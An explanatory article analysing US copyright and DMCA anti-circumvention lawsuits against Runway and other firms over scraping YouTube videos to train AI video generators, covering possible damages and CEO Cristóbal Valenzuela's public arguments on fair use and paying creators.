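Judges have so far mostly accepted the creators' theory at an early stage. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, one YouTuber sued another over clips used in commentary videos. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* reports that Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi, in California, treated the rolling cipher as an access control even though anyone could watch the videos. In April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein, who works in the same federal district as Kaplan, denied Udio's motion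 to dismiss (*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

An appeals ruling would carry much more weight. Yout, a website that saves YouTube videos and songs as files, sued the Recording Industry Association of America in 2020 to establish that its service was lawful. It lost in a Connecticut trial court in 2022 and appealed to the Second Circuit, which also covers New York. Van der Sar's *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (2025) describes the same disagreement as in the Udio case. Yout contends that freely viewable videos have no access restriction, while the record industry says that permission to watch a stream is not permission to download the file. Hellerstein invited the parties in the Udio case to alert him to the appeals decision, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio's motion to dismiss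 DMCA anti-circumvention claim* (2026). A Second Circuit ruling for Yout on access restrictions could end much of the New York case against Runway.

### The ruling against Runway and the parallel cases

Around the start of November 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss the proposed class action against Runway. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports that the judge found the creators' allegations under federal copyright law sufficient at this stage. The judge did not have to decide whether Runway took the videos or whether the spreadsheet is accurate. The creators can now seek Runway's records and sworn testimony from its employees, which could provide much better evidence than a leaked list.

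Runway's loss resembled several others. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports that in August a judge let creators proceed against Snap over YouTube videos allegedly used to train video generators. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, lost a similar motion on October 2. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge thought it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. The ruling on harm is useful to other creators because only a person "injured" by a violation can sue under the DMCA. Harm can be hard to show, since a downloaded video is still on YouTube and can earn money as before.

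A week later Judge Richard Seeborg ruled against Apple, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA* reports that Apple had argued the creators were suing under the wrong part of the law. This was presumably a version of the argument that YouTube controls only copying.

Together, these rulings carry less weight than they appear to, because each judge had to accept the creators' description of YouTube's technology at this stage. At summary judgment, experts can examine how the measures work and what each company's software did to get past them. YouTube's owner, Google, has much of the relevant knowledge but is not a party to the suits against Runway.

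Google has made its own section 1201 claim over scraping, in a suit against SerpApi, which automatically collects Google's search results and sells access to them. A judge in California dismissed the suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to file again. In a Techdirt post collected in *dmca 1201* (Masnick and Dark Helmet), Mike Masnick welcomed the decision and complained that Google had built its own business on scraping the web.

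Runway can cite that dismissal, but the facts are different. Google was protecting pages of search results, which are mostly links to and extracts from other people's work, while the creators say they own the videos Runway took. A New York judge ruled more favourably for Reddit, which had sued SerpApi over posts in Google's results. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that bot-blocking systems can be access controls even when people can see the same material. This reasoning is closer to the creators' theory and comes from the court where two of them are suing.

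### What the damages could be

For each act of circumvention, a court can award between $200 and $2,500. If Businessing proves that Runway downloaded 1,200 of its videos unlawfully, and the court counts each download as one act, the award would be between $240,000 and $3 million:

- 1,200 × $200 = $240,000
- 1,200 × $2,500 = $3,000,000

The statute does not define an "act", however. Gardner wants to count every extraction or use of a video as a separate violation. Counting uses seems wrong, because section 1201 forbids bypassing the protection on a video, not using the file afterwards. Runway could argue that it committed only one act, because it ran one downloading program against one system. If a court agreed, Businessing could get no more than $2,500 in statutory damages. Counting downloads seems more natural if the software had to get past the cipher again for each video.

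An infringement suit could be worth more to creators who registered their videos in time. Statutory damages for infringement usually start at $750 per work, so 1,200 registered videos would bring at least $900,000. But Runway could argue fair use in such a suit, and creators who had not registered in time could not claim statutory damages.

If a court certified a class of one million creators, each with a single downloaded video, the minimum award would be $200 million and the maximum $2.5 billion. The minimum is almost two thirds of what Runway raised from investors in February 2026. A court can reduce the damages if a company shows that it had no reason to believe it was breaking the law, but Runway would struggle to show this if the former employee is right that its software was designed to avoid detection.

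Class certification is likely to be contentious. Gardner defines his class as the creators whose videos Runway obtained by circumventing YouTube's protections, so a court would have to decide most of the case before anyone could know who belonged to it. Judges tend to dislike such definitions, but Gardner could rewrite his to cover everyone whose videos Runway downloaded. If Runway kept records of its downloads, the members would then be fairly easy to identify.

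## What Valenzuela says about fair use, disclosure and paying creators

Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, interviewed Valenzuela before an audience in New York in May 2025, nine months before the first YouTube creator sued Runway. Patel asked whether the company had trained on YouTube. His transcript, *Runway CEO Cris Valenzuela wants Hollywood to embrace AI video*, includes a long exchange about training data.

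### The question about YouTube

Patel suggested that Runway had trained on YouTube channels. Valenzuela answered that the company used "a variety of different data sets" and did not disclose how it trained its models. When Patel asked again, Valenzuela mentioned agreements and partnerships with other companies. He said the field was so competitive that "we're probably never going to tell how we do it."

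He neither admitted nor denied it. Earlier in the interview, Patel had mentioned reports that Runway trained on The Verge's own channel, and Valenzuela had not disputed those either. His silence is only weak evidence that the reports are right. He could easily have corrected Patel if they were wrong, but a company that artists are already suing over one model has reason to say nothing about the data behind another, whether or not the reports are true.

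Competition is a good reason for Runway to keep some things secret, such as how it filters and captions its footage, but a poor reason to refuse to say whether it trained on YouTube videos. Every rival knows how much video YouTube has, so confirming that Runway used it would teach them very little. Anastasis Germanidis was as vague as Valenzuela when TechCrunch asked him about Gen-3. He is now co-chief executive, according to Journal du Net's *Anastasis Germanidis (Runway)* (2026), so both of the company's leaders have declined to name its sources.

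Runway had been more open about Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the artists used what it disclosed against it in court. Legal caution probably explains Runway's later secrecy at least as well as competition does.

Law360 reported that a judge has let the YouTube creators' suit go ahead, so they may get a better answer than Patel did. Companies can rarely withhold relevant records altogether by claiming they are trade secrets. Judges usually limit who may read them instead, so the creators' lawyers could learn the answer long before the public does.

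### Students and databases

Patel also asked whether Runway would have to pay for the data it had used. Valenzuela responded by explaining what he thinks the models do:

1. A database stores works.
2. Runway's models do not store works. They are "students learning about data", and they pick up patterns.
3. The models use those patterns to create something "net new".
4. People should therefore think about training differently from the way they think about databases.

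This conclusion is weaker than a claim that training is lawful, and Valenzuela did not invoke fair use in making it. To turn it into a fair use defence, Runway's lawyers would have to show that the difference between a student and a database matters legally. They would find little support in the cases, since Google won despite keeping whole books in a database, and ROSS lost even though it never showed the headnotes to its customers.

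The second premise is also too strong. Valenzuela told Patel it was a "common misconception" that someone could type in a scene from a film and get that scene back. That is probably right for most scenes, but image generators have reproduced some of their training pictures almost exactly. Even if a model stored nothing, Runway would still have to justify the copies it made for training.

The claim about new output is more useful to Runway because it bears on whether the use is transformative. But after *Warhol*, Runway would also have to show that its purpose differs from that of the original footage.

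Judges and officials have disagreed about whether training is comparable to human learning. Judge Alsup accepted the comparison in *Bartz*, likening Anthropic's models to readers who hope to become writers. He called it "unthinkable" to charge people every time they drew on a book they remembered. But he added that readers may have to pay to get the book in the first place, which Anthropic had not done for its pirated library.

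Judge Chhabria rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning when he considered market harm, and he did not need it to find Meta's training transformative. He called the models "innovative tools" that could generate diverse text and do many other things, in a key passage that law professor Edward Lee quotes in his Senate testimony (Lee, 2025). Runway could make the same argument about video without claiming that its models learn as people do.

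The US Copyright Office's May 2025 report was the most critical. It pointed out that people remember works imperfectly, whereas training involves exact copies and produces a system that works at superhuman speed. It also observed that learning does not excuse every kind of copying, since a student cannot copy a whole library for the sake of education.

Even if Valenzuela is right that a model learns like a student, the comparison does not cover the downloading that the YouTube creators allege. A film student can watch YouTube for free, but if the same student used software to download thousands of videos, or took films from a pirate site, saying that it was for study would not be much of a defence.

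### The camera and the person using it

"I always think of Runway as a camera," Valenzuela told Patel when discussing what people make with it. Growing up in Chile, he watched many films on bootlegs recorded in cinemas. Society responded by banning recording in cinemas rather than banning cameras. He argues that people choose whether to use a general-purpose tool well or badly, so they should answer for the result.

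He seems to have taken the same view in *‘What’s Ethical AI?’*, an Ankler interview from soon after Runway released its Aleph video model in July 2025, where he said, "You take the responsibility." He also said regulation would "stifle" innovation. He had sounded more open to it in May, though he may have had different rules in mind. He told Patel then that some uses of AI should be prevented, with "systems of regulation and safety on top".

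The law mostly supports Valenzuela on secondary liability. In the 1984 Betamax case, the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders just because some buyers would use them to infringe copyright. *Cox v. Sony* has since strengthened that position, though Runway would still be liable if it encouraged people to infringe, which the artists allege it did.

The comparison works less well when the user did not ask for a copy. Somebody who films a cinema screen knows what is on it, but somebody who types a plain description into Runway could receive a close copy of footage they have never seen. Copyright infringement does not require knowledge, so on Valenzuela's view that user might be liable for something the model memorised.

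Runway also generates the video on computers it controls, whereas Sony sold its recorders and had no part in the copying, so a plaintiff could argue that Runway itself makes the infringing copy. Runway's best reply in New York would be a 2008 appeals ruling about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its servers. The court held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy. But that customer had chosen the programme, which is not true of someone who gets a memorised clip by accident.

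Valenzuela compares the model to both a student and a camera, and the two comparisons don't fit together well. If the model creates new things as a student does, it contributes something of its own to each video, and the user is less like a photographer. It is also odd that Runway needed so much of other people's footage to build it if it is a camera. He could reasonably say that it is a tool made by a process that resembles learning, but then neither comparison does much to settle the legal question, and a judge would have to look at what Runway copied and what the model produced.

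Valenzuela also treats the user as an artist with a camera in his opinion piece for The Information, *AI Creates Art. So We Need to Rethink How Copyright Protects Artists*. Despite the title, he mainly complains about who can own work made with AI. He argues that the law has adapted to new media such as photography and film, and that AI art is also human creativity helped by technology and deserves the same protection. He objects that the Copyright Office requires creators to control "every expressive detail" of what the AI produces.

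This overstates the Office's position. It will register a work that contains AI material, and copyright then covers whatever a person wrote, arranged or sufficiently altered. The Office refuses to protect material generated from a prompt alone, because it thinks prompts give the user too little control. Valenzuela disputes that view of the tools. He told VentureBeat in 2023 that there was "a lot of human agency" in making videos with Runway, because people try many versions and choose among them. By February 2026, he saw AI as leading to a completely new art form, according to NYU Tisch's *ITP Alum Cristóbal Valenzuela, CEO of Runway, Featured in Post Next 50* (2026).

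Valenzuela's position on authorship is consistent with his position on responsibility, since the user gets both the copyright and the blame. It is harder to reconcile with the student argument. If artists won the protection Valenzuela wants for them, they would have the same kind of right in their films that YouTube creators already have in their videos, and another company could still train on those films and say that its model was only learning.

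### The brief supporting OpenAI

Runway itself has made a more explicit case for fair use. In late October 2026, it joined Midjourney, its co-defendant in the artists' suit, in a 35-page amicus brief (a submission from outsiders to a case) supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in the litigation before Judge Stein in New York. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs on November 6.

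Runway and Midjourney argue that generative AI drives human creativity rather than diminishing it, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026). They conclude that the public benefits of training on copyrighted works weigh strongly towards fair use. The Supreme Court considered public benefit when assessing market harm in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), and found it fair for Google to reuse part of Oracle's Java code in Android. The Copyright Alliance argues in its own brief that *Oracle* is distinguishable. One clear difference is that the code was largely functional, unlike a film.

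The brief also has to connect the benefit to the unlicensed copying. People might benefit about as much from a video generator if Runway had paid for its training footage. Publishers' groups made this point in a brief quoted in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* (Albanese, 2026). They objected to uncompensated use "where licensing is practical, beneficial, and commercially reasonable". A group of AI start-ups also sided with the authors and publishers. Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and directors, took no official side but argued that training licences are workable.

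Runway could answer that only the richest companies could afford to license enough video. That is plausible for millions of short clips whose owners are hard to trace, but much less so for the films of a large studio, which has a licensing department.

The claim about creativity also conflicts with Chhabria's market dilution theory. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that at least 44 of the 56 briefs discussed the theory. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the example of readers who buy AI-assisted romances instead of *Bridgerton*. It argued that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to keep the new books off the market if they do not infringe.

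The US Justice Department takes a similar view, and in September 2026 it filed a statement urging Stein to find that training is fair use. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that the department wants judges to assess training separately from what a model later produces. Sag, a law professor, says the department rejected market dilution and noted that Chhabria had discussed it without briefing from the parties. The statement is much better for Runway than the Copyright Office's report, though neither binds Stein.

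Some of what Valenzuela tells customers would help plaintiffs in the copyright disputes. He told Patel he hoped the cost of making any piece of content would fall to the cost of running the model. He expected "billions of people making high-end content", and said traditional media companies that had not yet realised this were "probably very scared". He meant it as good news for people like his younger self, who did not own a camera until he was 27, but a plaintiff could quote it as Runway's own prediction that generated video will compete with existing films on a huge scale.

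A prediction does not prove lost sales, and proof can be hard to get. In October, Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human ones, after OpenAI's lawyers accused its author of hiding a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies having one.

The brief is also hard to reconcile with Valenzuela's answer when Patel asked whether Runway could survive if OpenAI lost to the *New York Times* and creators everywhere demanded payment. Valenzuela replied that it was a mistake to reduce the whole industry to chatbots, because video works very differently. He has a point about the differences, but seventeen months later Runway asked a judge to rule for OpenAI, the best-known chatbot company. Runway evidently thinks that a loss for OpenAI could hurt it.

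### Whether creators should be paid

Patel rephrased the question, asking whether Runway's finances would hold up if hundreds of YouTubers asked for money. Valenzuela said the answer "goes back to what these models are doing" and did not say yes or no. Runway was not yet profitable at the time.

Valenzuela predicted that concerns about copyright would change as people understood the technology. He described a dinner with the producer of a major show, who said he was very much against AI. Valenzuela showed him how Runway worked, and about 25 minutes later the producer was "on board". The argument is that people object to AI because they misunderstand it, so their objections will fade once they have used it.

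That may well be true of people who think a prompt produces a finished film, but it has little to do with payment. A YouTuber could understand how a diffusion model works, enjoy using Runway and still want to be paid for the videos that trained it. Valenzuela had expressed sympathy for worried artists in the 2023 VentureBeat interview, but he was talking about whether AI would replace them.

His most concrete statement on payment was that Runway had "done partnerships to get data that we need in particular ways". The clearest example is its deal with Getty Images, the photo and video agency. In December 2023 the two companies announced a video generator for business customers that would draw on Getty's licensed library and that customers could adapt with their own footage. The companies did not publish financial terms. Getty shares revenue from its own image generator with contributors, so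 some of Runway's money might reach photographers and film-makers, but only those whose work Getty already sells.

The Lionsgate deal of September 2024 also involved training. The notes to the podcast version of the interview, Patel's *Why Runway CEO Cris Valenzuela thinks AI filmmaking is the future* (2025), link to a Verge report that Runway would "train on [Lionsgate's] catalog of video". Runway was to build a custom model for the studio's own use. This was a licence of a sort, but Lionsgate gave access to its films to get a tool, and it may well have paid Runway. When Patel asked whether studios paid for Runway, Valenzuela said, "For businesses, we charge." Directors and actors would not automatically receive anything, because a studio normally owns the copyright in its films.

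AMC Networks, the television company, made a deal with Runway in June 2025 that was mainly about using its tools, with plans to make marketing images and visualise shows before filming them. The Ankler also mentions deals with Netflix and Disney. Both companies' YouTube channels appear in the leaked spreadsheet, so Runway may have trained on its customers' videos without permission. A studio in that position can raise the matter when it negotiates a price, but most YouTubers have no comparable bargaining power.

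Runway does pay individual artists through its Hundred Film Fund, which it launched in September 2024 with $5 million for up to a hundred films made partly with AI. The grants, which include money and credits for Runway's tools, are for new films. A YouTuber whose videos Runway had used could apply, but the grant would depend on the proposed film and would not compensate for the earlier use.

None of these arrangements pays people for work that Runway used without a licence. The Getty and Lionsgate deals could weaken Runway's legal position, because rights holders can cite them as evidence that a licensing market for training video exists. Runway could reply that a deal with one large library does not show that it could have licensed video from a million YouTubers.
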